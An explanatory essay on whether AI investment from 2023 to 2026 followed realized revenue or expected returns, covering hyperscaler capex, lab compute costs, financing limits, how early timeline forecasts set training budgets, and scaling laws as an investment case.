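# Expected returns and realized revenue as drivers of AI investment, 2023 to 2026

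## What it means for spending to follow revenue or expectations

Between 2023 and 2026, technology companies spent far more on artificial intelligence than they earned from selling it. Much of the money was capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, in this case chips, servers and data centres. Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle did most of the building. The industry calls such companies hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centres. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the five companies' combined capex at $150 billion in 2023 and $381 billion in 2025, with a forecast of about $755 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure equals roughly 2.4 percent of annual US output. Frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, rent much of this capacity. The best known are OpenAI,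 which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Companies normally spend before they earn. A railway company, for example, lays track before it sells tickets. It is unclear, however, what set the size of AI budgets. Companies may have raised them as AI sales grew, or because they expected a much larger payoff later. They may also have spent because they had spare cash from older businesses or feared what their rivals would do. The answer matters for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, because these forecasts depend on an assumption about how fast budgets grow.

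### Levels of spending and revenue

AI spending comes at three levels. A training run is the computation that produces one model. A lab's yearly compute bill also covers experiments, unreleased models, and inference, which means running finished models for customers. Industry capex is the total that data centre owners spend on building data centres.

OpenAI's accounts for 2024 show how much hangs on the choice of level. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference. Revenue was around $3.7 billion, so sales covered a little over half of the compute bill. But the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released cost only about $500 million, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Sales covered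 those seven times over. Somebody who says that OpenAI's revenue paid for its training runs and somebody who says that its revenue fell far short of its compute costs can both be right. (The compute figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.)

No fixed multiplier converts spending on final training runs into total research compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs account for about 10 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12 percent at the Chinese lab Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, another Chinese lab, with wide error bars on each estimate.

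The revenue figure also depends on how it is measured. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave the company's 2024 revenue as $6 billion, compared with the $3.7 billion above. Friar was reporting annualized revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, while realized revenue counts sales already made. For a company that triples in size every year, the annualized figure is much higher. OpenAI spent about $1.80 on compute for each dollar of realized revenue, but only about $1.10 for each dollar of annualized revenue. On Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025 and had $4.5 billion of revenue, a ratio of about $1.50 per dollar.

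Industry capex also differs from what the labs spend. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers, so a cloud company pays for a data centre up front and the lab pays rent on it over several years. Adding the two together would count the same chips twice. Cloud companies also have many other tenants. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Some capex is unrelated to AI. Wachter and Wachter note that the five companies' spending in 2022, already $155 billion, included warehouses, delivery networks and offices. Dividing industry capex by the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore includes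 many costs that those two companies' sales were never meant to cover.

The narrowest measure of revenue is sales of AI products, such as ChatGPT subscriptions. Cloud revenue is a wider measure, but it partly counts the same money again, because OpenAI uses some of its subscription income to rent computing from cloud companies. When OpenAI pays that rent with investors' money instead, cloud revenue rises even though no customer has bought an AI product. Whole-firm revenue is the widest measure and includes advertising, retail and ordinary software.

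As whole firms, the hyperscalers looked much less financially stretched than the labs. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's operating cash flow, the cash its businesses bring in before investment, rose 30 percent to $148.5 billion over the twelve months to early 2026. Its free cash flow, which is what remains after capex, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion. Amazon as a whole therefore still brought in slightly more cash than it spent on capex, but whole-firm accounts don't show whether AI sales would have covered the AI part of that spending.

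### Two spending rules and a funding limit

The idea that spending follows revenue has a simple form:

B(t) = a × R(t−1)

Here B(t) is the AI budget in year t, R(t−1) is AI revenue in the year before, and a is a constant. With a = 0.5, a company spends half of last year's AI revenue. The constant can exceed 1 if outside funding covers the difference. Under the revenue-tied rule, the budget cannot persistently grow faster than revenue, because with a fixed a it grows at the same rate revenue did a year earlier.

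Under the expected-return rule, a company goes ahead with a project as long as

E[P(1)] / (1+r) + E[P(2)] / (1+r)² + … > C

where C is the cost today, E[P(1)] is the payoff that the company expects one year from now, E[P(2)] the payoff it expects in two years, and r is the yearly return that its investors require. The company starts with its best project and works down the list until the next one would no longer cover its cost. Past revenue appears nowhere in the formula.

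Wachter and Wachter use a standard version of this rule, in which firms add capital until the extra output they expect from one more dollar of it equals r + δ, the required return plus the rate at which the equipment loses value. If investors want 10 percent and chips lose 20 percent of their value a year, a dollar's worth of chips must bring in an expected 30 cents over the coming year. Wachter and Wachter take the capex projected through 2027 as given and calculate that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to make it worthwhile. This method infers companies' expectations from their spending by assuming that they invest by the expected-return rule, so the result is not evidence that they do.

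Whatever rule a company follows, it has to find the money:

B(t) ≤ operating cash + new debt + new equity

Savings can raise the limit for a while. For a lab that rents its computers, compute is already an operating cost, so this formula has to use operating cash before compute costs are subtracted.

The three sources also differ in cost. *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, 1988) describes a financing hierarchy in which a firm's own cash is the cheapest source. Debt costs more as the firm takes on more of it. New shares can cost the most, because outside investors cannot easily tell a good company from a bad one and so demand a discount. A project worth funding from a company's own cash may therefore not be worth selling shares to fund. By January 2026 AI companies were moving along this hierarchy. The Bank for International Settlements, in *Financing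 the AI boom* (2026), expected the scale of planned investment to push firms from operating cash towards debt.

### The same revenue under each rule

Two hypothetical firms, Ledger and Prospect, have identical AI sales of $10 billion in year 1, $20 billion in year 2 and $40 billion in year 3.

Ledger follows the revenue-tied rule with a = 0.5. It spends $5 billion in year 2 and $10 billion in year 3.

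Prospect follows the expected-return rule. Each year it can build a data centre for $30 billion. If the technology works out, the data centre will bring in profits worth $100 billion in today's money. Otherwise it will earn nothing. In year 2 Prospect's managers put the chance of success at 50 percent. The expected payoff is $50 billion, so they build, spending three times the previous year's revenue. In year 3 disappointing research results lead them to cut their estimate to 20 percent. The expected payoff falls to $20 billion, so Prospect builds nothing, although its sales have just doubled. Ledger doubles its budget in the same year.

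The funding limit makes the rules harder to tell apart. Suppose Prospect has $6 billion of operating cash in year 2 and lenders will advance no more than the previous year's revenue, $10 billion. Prospect can then spend at most $16 billion, however good its prospects are. If its prospects stay good and lenders keep to their formula, its budget will rise with its revenue, and its spending will look much like Ledger's to an outsider.

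Prospect can also come to resemble Ledger without any lenders. Suppose its managers expect sales to double every year, because sales always have, and spend half of the coming year's expected sales on compute. Expected sales are 2 × R(t−1), so the budget is B(t) = R(t−1). This is the revenue-tied rule with a = 1, even though the managers based the budget only on expected sales.

### Revenue as money and revenue as evidence

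Revenue is therefore both a source of funds and evidence about future revenue. It loosened the funding limit in the example with lenders and changed the forecast in the example with extrapolation. Both effects link revenue to spending, so the link alone is not enough to tell which effect produced it.

Economists have debated a similar question for decades. Fazzari and colleagues studied 422 American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984 and sorted them by the share of income they paid out as dividends. They reasoned that a growing firm that pays out almost nothing probably needs all the money it makes. Investment at these low-dividend firms followed cash flow more closely than at the others, even after controlling for Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the replacement cost of its assets, which is a rough measure of expected profits. They concluded that a shortage of funds was holding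 investment back.

The economists who discussed the paper at its first presentation were impressed but had doubts. James Poterba pointed out that a jump in cash flow means more money now and possibly better profits later, so if q measures expectations badly, cash flow will reflect whatever q misses. Christopher Sims added that investment should move with cash flow even if every firm could borrow freely, since a firm learns about its own future from its cash flow. Kaplan and Zingales, in *Do Financing Constraints Explain Why Investment is Correlated with Cash Flow?*, then re-examined the 49 firms with the lowest dividends. They found some question about access to funds in only 15 percent of the yearly records, and investment was more closely linked to cash flow at the firms that looked less short of money. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied in *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful*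 that this analysis had misclassified the firms. The dispute is a reason not to read much into a chart on which AI revenue and AI spending rise together.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described revenue both as evidence of future demand and as a source of funds. He explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a lab must reserve data centres one to two years before it uses them, so it has to buy on a forecast. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of that year and had been growing tenfold annually. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion, but relying on that trend is risky. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought compute for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, it would go bankrupt. He also said that a lab which spent everything on training and served no customers could not raise money or buy more compute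 the next year. In that case revenue is both evidence and a source of funds, because sales help persuade investors to provide money.

In Friar's account of OpenAI, spending also drives revenue. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by its power supply, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar wrote that revenue pays for the next round of compute, that the company commits capital against "real demand signals", and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. All three claims may be true, but it is impossible to tell how much each explains from three yearly observations in which compute and revenue rose at about the same pace.

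### What four explanations predict

Telling the explanations apart requires cases where their predictions differ, such as a year when AI sales disappoint but long-run forecasts stay high.

| Explanation | What AI spending should follow | If AI sales disappoint but forecasts hold | Who should spend most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue-led | Recent AI revenue, at a fairly steady ratio | Budgets shrink | Companies with the largest AI sales |
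| Expectation-led | Forecast demand and news about what AI can do | Budgets hold, with borrowing if necessary | Companies that expect the highest returns, whatever they earn now |
| Led by cash from older businesses | Operating cash of the whole firm | Budgets hold while advertising, retail and software keep paying | Rich, established companies |
| Led by rivalry | Competitors' budgets | Budgets hold until a competitor cuts | Companies with most to lose by falling behind |

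Alan Blinder, another discussant of the 1988 paper, offered a version of the cash explanation when he suggested that managers may be like mountain climbers and invest money "because it is there". If available cash alone drove investment, AI spending should level off near the point where operating cash runs out. Heavy spending by a lab with no older business would also be hard to explain, unless the lab was funded by someone else's spare cash. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' capex had been growing about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow about 23 percent, trends that would cross around the third quarter of 2026. Companies' spending near such a crossing is better evidence for distinguishing the cash explanation from the expectation-led one than their spending over any number of years when cash was plentiful.

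Rivalry is the hardest to isolate. The Brussels research institute Bruegel (2024) observed that companies kept raising AI capex on the argument that they could not risk missing the opportunity. That argument could reflect fear of competitors, or it could be an ordinary forecast of high returns put more dramatically. The two also overlap in theory, because the return on a data centre should include the business its owner would lose without it. When the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that $1 trillion of compute is worth more than $300 billion if a competitor is buying $1 trillion, Amodei conceded some gain but replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. A clearer sign of rivalry would be one company cutting its budget and the others following, with no change in anybody's forecast of demand.

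Different explanations of the four can also hold for different companies at the same time. A hyperscaler with a huge advertising business and a lab that depends on selling new shares face different funding limits, so there is no reason to expect one row of the table to fit both.

### Why forecasting models need a spending path

Many models of AI timelines, which estimate when transformative AI will arrive, treat computation as the main bottleneck. They ask how much of it a transformative system would need and when somebody could afford that much. Affordability has three parts, as Epoch AI sets out in a summary of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, an early and influential example: better algorithms, cheaper computation, and willingness to spend, meaning the most that anyone would pay for the compute of one training run in a given year. Multiplied together they give effective compute:

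effective compute = dollars spent × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive requires an assumption about spending. Suppose that transformative AI needs about 1,000 times today's effective compute, and that better chips and algorithms together double the effective compute a dollar buys every year. If spending stays flat, reaching that level takes about ten years. If spending also doubles every year, effective compute quadruples annually and it takes about five years.

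A model can treat spending as exogenous or endogenous. Exogenous spending follows a path fixed in advance, such as a budget that doubles every two years up to some ceiling, regardless of what happens in the model. The model calculates endogenous spending from its other quantities. The revenue-tied rule is endogenous if the model also calculates AI revenue. Better AI then sells more, higher sales raise the next budget, and that budget pays for better AI, so a disappointing product slows later spending and progress.

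The expected-return rule can be endogenous too. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, an imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment, including investment in AI, to maximize the discounted value of all future consumption. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks, output rises, and the planner reinvests part of the gain. An optional component makes investors uncertain about the compute needed for automation, which generally lowers their spending. However, the planner has no rivals or lenders, and it counts benefits to society that no company could collect. The resulting spending path is therefore closer to what an economy might sensibly spend than to what Amazon or OpenAI would spend.

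Whether a spending path follows revenue or expectations, it has to measure the same kind of spending as the model. Willingness to spend refers to a single training run, while most published figures cover compute bills or capex. A forecaster who treats a doubling of hyperscaler capex as a doubling of the largest training budget assumes that labs' share of the industry's computers and the largest run's share of labs' compute both stayed the same.

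## 2018 to mid-2023: how early timeline models set spending

Between 2018 and mid-2023, forecasters proposed several rules for how much the largest training run would cost. For 2024, they give figures from $35 million to more than $200 billion. All are for a single run, not a lab's yearly compute bill or the industry's capex. The reasoning behind several of the rules mentions revenue, but none of the rules calculates spending from past AI sales.

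### The 2018 compute trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) provided an influential early estimate of how fast AI training runs were growing. It estimated the computation behind well-known AI results and found that the largest training runs had doubled in size every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, used more than 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

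The trend measured computation, but OpenAI also discussed its cost. The hardware used for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so the absolute limit seemed far off. Most neural network computation was used for inference, and a company could switch chips bought for inference to training if the economic incentive was strong enough. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually slow the trend but did not estimate when.

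*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) did so two months later. The calculation uses three numbers: how fast the cost of the largest experiment is growing, what it costs now, and the most anyone could pay. Computation per experiment was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Cheaper chips therefore offset little of the growth, and the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, based on a reported hardware cost of $35 million and Google's public cloud prices.

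Carey based the spending ceiling on big government projects. By Carey's figures, the United States spent about 1 percent of annual GDP on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5 percent on NASA during the Apollo programme. One percent of GDP in 2018 was $200 billion, and on trend a single run would cost that much in five to six years. Private firms would reach their limit sooner. Amazon and Google each had a research and development budget of about $20 billion, and a single run would cost that much in 3.5 to 4.5 years. (These periods are 7 to 9 percent too long, because Carey's footnotes confuse the number of years a tenfold rise takes with the size of the yearly rise.) Even a thousandfold fall in the price of computation, on top of the usual improvement, would delay these limits by only three or four years.

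At Carey's growth rates, the cost of a training run would rise from $10 million in mid-2018 to between $200 billion and $2 trillion by mid-2024. By 2030, even the slower rate would put the cost at about forty times the output of the world economy. Carey reasonably concluded that the trend had to stop within 3.5 to 10 years, and might stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than people hoped.

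The trend stopped almost at once. A later note, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, reported that the compute used in the largest known experiments doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend would have produced about ten doublings. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, reported that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 model that popularized deep learning, only one doubling more than OpenAI had found for 2017.

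Growth had slowed but continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that training costs rose by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, between 2009 and mid-2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.56 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $50 million to $233 billion in about seven and a half years. Epoch AI used $233 billion, about 1 percent of US GDP in 2021, as a threshold because in 2020 Ajeya Cotra had used 1 percent of GDP as a ceiling.

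### Cotra's path from $1 billion towards 1 percent of GDP

Cotra wrote her report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. She called the method biological anchors because it uses quantities in biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation transformative AI needs. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, the key assumption is that a model using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative.

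Cotra projected that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years, and eventually level off at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the passages in which Cotra derived these figures.

Cotra guessed that the most expensive run so far was an unreleased one costing $2 million to $8 million. Spending on the largest run would have to double about every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025, which she thought consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies such as Google. She expected a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Her forecast did not require AI sales to fund this spending. She thought excitement about deep learning would let several companies spend a few hundred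 million dollars on a run "while only having to demonstrate promising research results" or a product of very modest value.

For the years after 2025, Cotra considered how much a company that had already paid for a $1 billion training run could raise by 2040 if it had a chance to train a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Such companies had market values close to $1 trillion. Cotra guessed that one of them could borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, and she expected the companies to grow. A project costing hundreds of billions of dollars therefore looked feasible by 2040. Because part of that money would go to salaries, data and smaller experiments, she put the cost of the whole project at 2 to 10 times the compute cost of its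 final training run, and settled on $100 billion for the final run.

A rise from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 is 6.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra's text rounds this to about two years. Hadshar gives the value in her model as 2.5 years, and Cotra agreed when she reviewed the comparison that it made sense to apply that figure from 2025 onwards. With a constant doubling time of D years, the cost of the largest run in year t, before it meets the ceiling, is:

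S(t) = $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025) / D)

The table shows the path for both doubling times. The ceiling starts at $233 billion in 2021 and grows by 3 percent a year, the rate Cotra assumes for GDP growth.

| Year | Largest run, doubling every 2 years | Largest run, doubling every 2.5 years | Ceiling (1 percent of US GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $262 billion |
| 2026 | $1.4 billion | $1.3 billion | $270 billion |
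| 2027 | $2.0 billion | $1.7 billion | $278 billion |
| 2028 | $2.8 billion | $2.3 billion | $287 billion |
| 2029 | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $295 billion |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $4.0 billion | $304 billion |

The GDP ceiling is the best-known part of the rule, but it doesn't limit spending this decade. In 2030, the ceiling is still more than fifty times the projected cost. Spending would reach it in the early 2040s on the faster path and in the late 2040s on the slower one.

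Cotra based her limit of 1 percent of American GDP for one training run on the same two megaprojects that Carey had used. On her figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo about 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years. That is roughly 0.3 and 0.9 percent of GDP per year, so her limit is slightly more than the share spent on Apollo in a peak year. The limit could be too low, because technology companies sell to the whole world, and 1 percent of world output would be about four times as much. It could also be too high, because a single company could spend 1 percent of American GDP on one run only if wealth became very concentrated.

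Cotra based her spending path on how much a company could raise, using cash balances, market values and the cost of past megaprojects. A company with no AI sales could have had the same cash and market value. Her path slightly resembles the expected-return rule, because the potential return from a transformative model motivates the spending, but she did not estimate that return. Applying the rule properly would require estimating how much the model would add to the world economy, how much of that its developer could keep, and how much it would then be rational to invest.

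She revised the report in August 2022 and moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Her only change to the spending forecast was to call a $1 billion training run by 2025 "a little less likely" than before. She was responding to that year's fall in technology shares, and so to how easily companies could raise money. She also raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar could buy. The newest chips delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar as the chip she had used as a reference, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and developers were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed where she had assumed a third. Multiplied together, these corrections come to a factor of roughly ten.

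### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on various existential risks. One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million. Only about 30 superforecasters answered the questions relevant to Cotra's model.

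The tournament did not ask for a doubling time. Hadshar inferred one by fitting steady exponential growth to the median answers for 2024 and 2050, which are 26 years apart:

doubling time = 26 × ln 2 / ln(2050 cost / 2024 cost)

The resulting doubling time was 8.4 years. At that rate, spending would grow about 8.5 times by 2050, which implies a median forecast of around $300 million for that year. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2050 to cost less than a third of what Cotra expected for 2025. Even at the high end of their range, $70 million in 2024 and a doubling every 6.7 years, spending would reach $1 billion only around 2050.

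On the median curve, the largest run costs about $38 million in 2025 and $57 million in 2030. These two figures are less reliable than the $35 million figure because the curve leaves out forecasters' answers for 2030. If they expected fast growth in the 2020s and then a long plateau, an average over 26 years would not show it. At least one team expected a plateau after 2030 because cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size.

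Many forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor, and the pause in growth after 2018 made those costs look stable. One team calculated that an experiment in 2021 would have had to cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion to stay on the old trend. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost only $4.6 million. The same team cited the argument that an experiment on that trend would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could spend. Other teams noted that Meta and Google were cutting costs and that developers were running short of text to train on. One suggested that researchers had been spending for status and that companies would soon become more rational about spending.

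Forecasters who gave higher figures cited competition between rich companies or the chance of a national megaproject. One team came close to tying spending to revenue when it wrote that developers would spend more as AI created more value. It used this to explain the forecasts above its median of $25 million for 2024.

Part of the gap with Cotra may come from unreleased models. Cotra assumed that the most expensive run at any time would probably be unreleased and cost 2 to 8 times as much as the public ones. The tournament question also covered unreleased models, but Hadshar found no mention of them in the forecasters' arguments. Multiplying the forecasters' $35 million by 8 gives $280 million, close to Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million for 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate of the most expensive run to date, the low starting point was already wrong by 2023. The starting point matters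 less to the forecast than the doubling time, which Hadshar identified as the largest source of disagreement among the inputs compared.

### Davidson's capability trigger

Carey, Cotra and the tournament forecasters all projected spending independently of AI's capabilities. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, made spending depend on AI progress. In his model, spending grows slowly at first. Once AI visibly automates work, companies and governments realize what more capable systems would be worth, and spending grows faster.

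Davidson's model determines training spending through a feedback loop. The effective compute in the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform, weighted by their economic value in 2020. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms and raises GDP. The larger economy then spends more on training, which makes the next run bigger.

Davidson's report mainly estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation. In a simple version of the model, with rising human investment but no help from AI, the transition takes about 8 years. A more careful version with extra bottlenecks takes 12 years. When Davidson adds the effects of automation,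 the time falls to 5 years. Both faster research and a richer economy contribute to that fall, so it does not measure the effect of the extra spending alone.

Spending cannot speed up indefinitely, because the world has a limited number of AI chips. In the simple version, the effective compute of the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, or fivefold. Growth later drops to about 0.4, or two and a half times a year. A developer can initially enlarge its run by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Once that share can rise no further, the run can grow only as fast as the chip supply and the technology improve. On these figures the rising share contributes about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is a doubling every year. (Both rates include better chips and algorithms, so neither is a growth rate for dollars.)

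Davidson defined the share of tasks by what AI "could readily automate". A task counts if organizations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority, even if they have not yet done so. AI capabilities can therefore advance without a matching rise in sales. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* describes a case in which capabilities advance quickly while regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of the economy, perhaps for decades. In that case, a spending boom could start under a rule triggered by capability but not under one tied to revenue.

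Davidson does use revenue as a rough gauge of capability. He inferred that AI could automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks at the time, because published estimates put the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion. The 20 percent mark would correspond to about $10 trillion a year of extra output. An investor who used sales to judge when the trigger was near would be treating revenue as evidence, in the sense of the previous section, rather than as the source of funding.

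### Which rules depend on earned revenue

A simple test is to suppose that AI companies sell nothing and see whether the projected spending changes.

| Rule | Type | Largest run in 2024 | Largest run in 2030 | If AI sales were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 trend, in Carey's dollars | Trend, until it hits a budget or GDP ceiling | $200 billion to $2 trillion, ignoring the ceiling | More than world output, ignoring the ceiling | No change |
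| Cotra, 2020 | Trend, with a GDP cap | About $250 million | $4.0 billion to $5.7 billion | No change |
| Tournament median, 2022 | Trend through two judgements | $35 million | About $57 million | No change |
| Davidson, 2023 | Triggered by capability | Depends on the simulation | Depends on the simulation | Slower growth, if AI adds less to GDP |

Cotra gave no figure for 2024. The $250 million is calculated back from her $1 billion for 2025, assuming spending doubles every six months.

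None of the four models ties spending to revenue. Davidson's comes closest, since in it AI use raises GDP and GDP raises spending, but GDP is a poor stand-in for what AI developers earn. If competition forced developers to sell AI almost at cost, their customers would keep most of the benefit. GDP could then rise a lot while developers made little money to spend on training.

Cotra's rule and Carey's ceiling for private firms both depend on the money of a whole technology company, most of which came from advertising, software and retail. They are therefore closer to the explanation that cash from older businesses pays for AI.

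Tying spending in Cotra's model to revenue would require a forecast of AI sales for every year, which the model does not include. If developers spent half of the previous year's AI revenue on the largest training run, for example, the $5.7 billion run in 2030 would require $11.4 billion of sales in 2029. If sales were only half that, the budget would fall to $2.85 billion, whereas in Cotra's model it would stay at $5.7 billion.

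## 2020 to 2023: scaling laws become a case for investing

Forecasters who projected the cost of the largest training run mostly assumed that somebody would want to pay for it. From 2020, AI labs could offer potential funders a numerical argument for doing so. Researchers had found that a language model's error falls along a predictable curve as its training compute grows. A lab could therefore estimate how much ten times the compute would reduce the error, but not what that reduction would be worth.

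### The scaling law and its correction

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure its error, or loss, as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When they divided compute between model size and data in the best way, the loss followed a simple formula:

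L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, an 11 percent reduction. The next tenfold increase reduces the remaining loss by another 11 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

Under this formula, loss can keep falling toward zero, but no model can reach zero loss because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues expected the formula to fail at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) Gopher, a model that Google's DeepMind lab built soon afterwards, came close to that point, using about 6,700 petaflop/s-days.

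Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

Hoffmann and colleagues' main correction was to how compute should be divided between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, the 2020 results favoured a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing each about 3.2 times. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which used the same amount of compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The correction also had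 commercial value, because a model a quarter of the size is much cheaper to run for customers.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a chart and found a better fit: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.974, of which 1.817 is the floor. Ten times the compute would be enough to train a model with about 221 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens, which would lower the predicted loss to 1.921.

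That is a fall of only 2.7 percent, but the part of the loss above the floor falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 percent. If chips and algorithms stay the same, the larger run costs ten times as much. For revenue to keep pace with training costs, customers would have to pay ten times as much in total for a model whose loss above the floor is a third lower. The formula does not predict whether they would.

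### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

A lab can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so a failed run is expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using a scaling law to reduce that risk. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a curve relating loss L to compute C, L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is a floor on the loss. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI extended the curve to predict the model's final loss on in-house code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

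OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions held up well, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Other abilities were harder to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had scored worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

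### From compute to profit

The scaling law describes only how more compute lowers error. To expect a profit, an investor must also believe that lower error will bring new abilities, that customers will pay for those abilities, and that the developer will keep enough of the money.

By 2023, two large sets of experiments had given strong evidence that more compute lowers error, and GPT-4 had extended the pattern to a commercial model. The 2024 refit changed the constants but kept the shape of the curve. The law is still an observed regularity without an accepted explanation, so an investor who pays for ten times more compute is extrapolating from past results. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why cross-entropy loss follows a power law.

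It was much less certain whether lower error would bring useful abilities. Kaplan and colleagues left the question open in 2020. GPT-4's results in 2023 were encouraging but uneven. It scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom 10 percent for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and its score on the HumanEval coding test rose from 48 to 67 percent. But its mark in Advanced Placement English Literature did not change, and it stayed below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests.

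*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty of predicting models' abilities to the format of multiple-choice tests. A model gets a question right when it gives the correct option more probability than each wrong one. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of both the correct and wrong options will change. Abilities have nevertheless kept improving. By 2026, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic was merging more than 80 percent of its production code through Claude.

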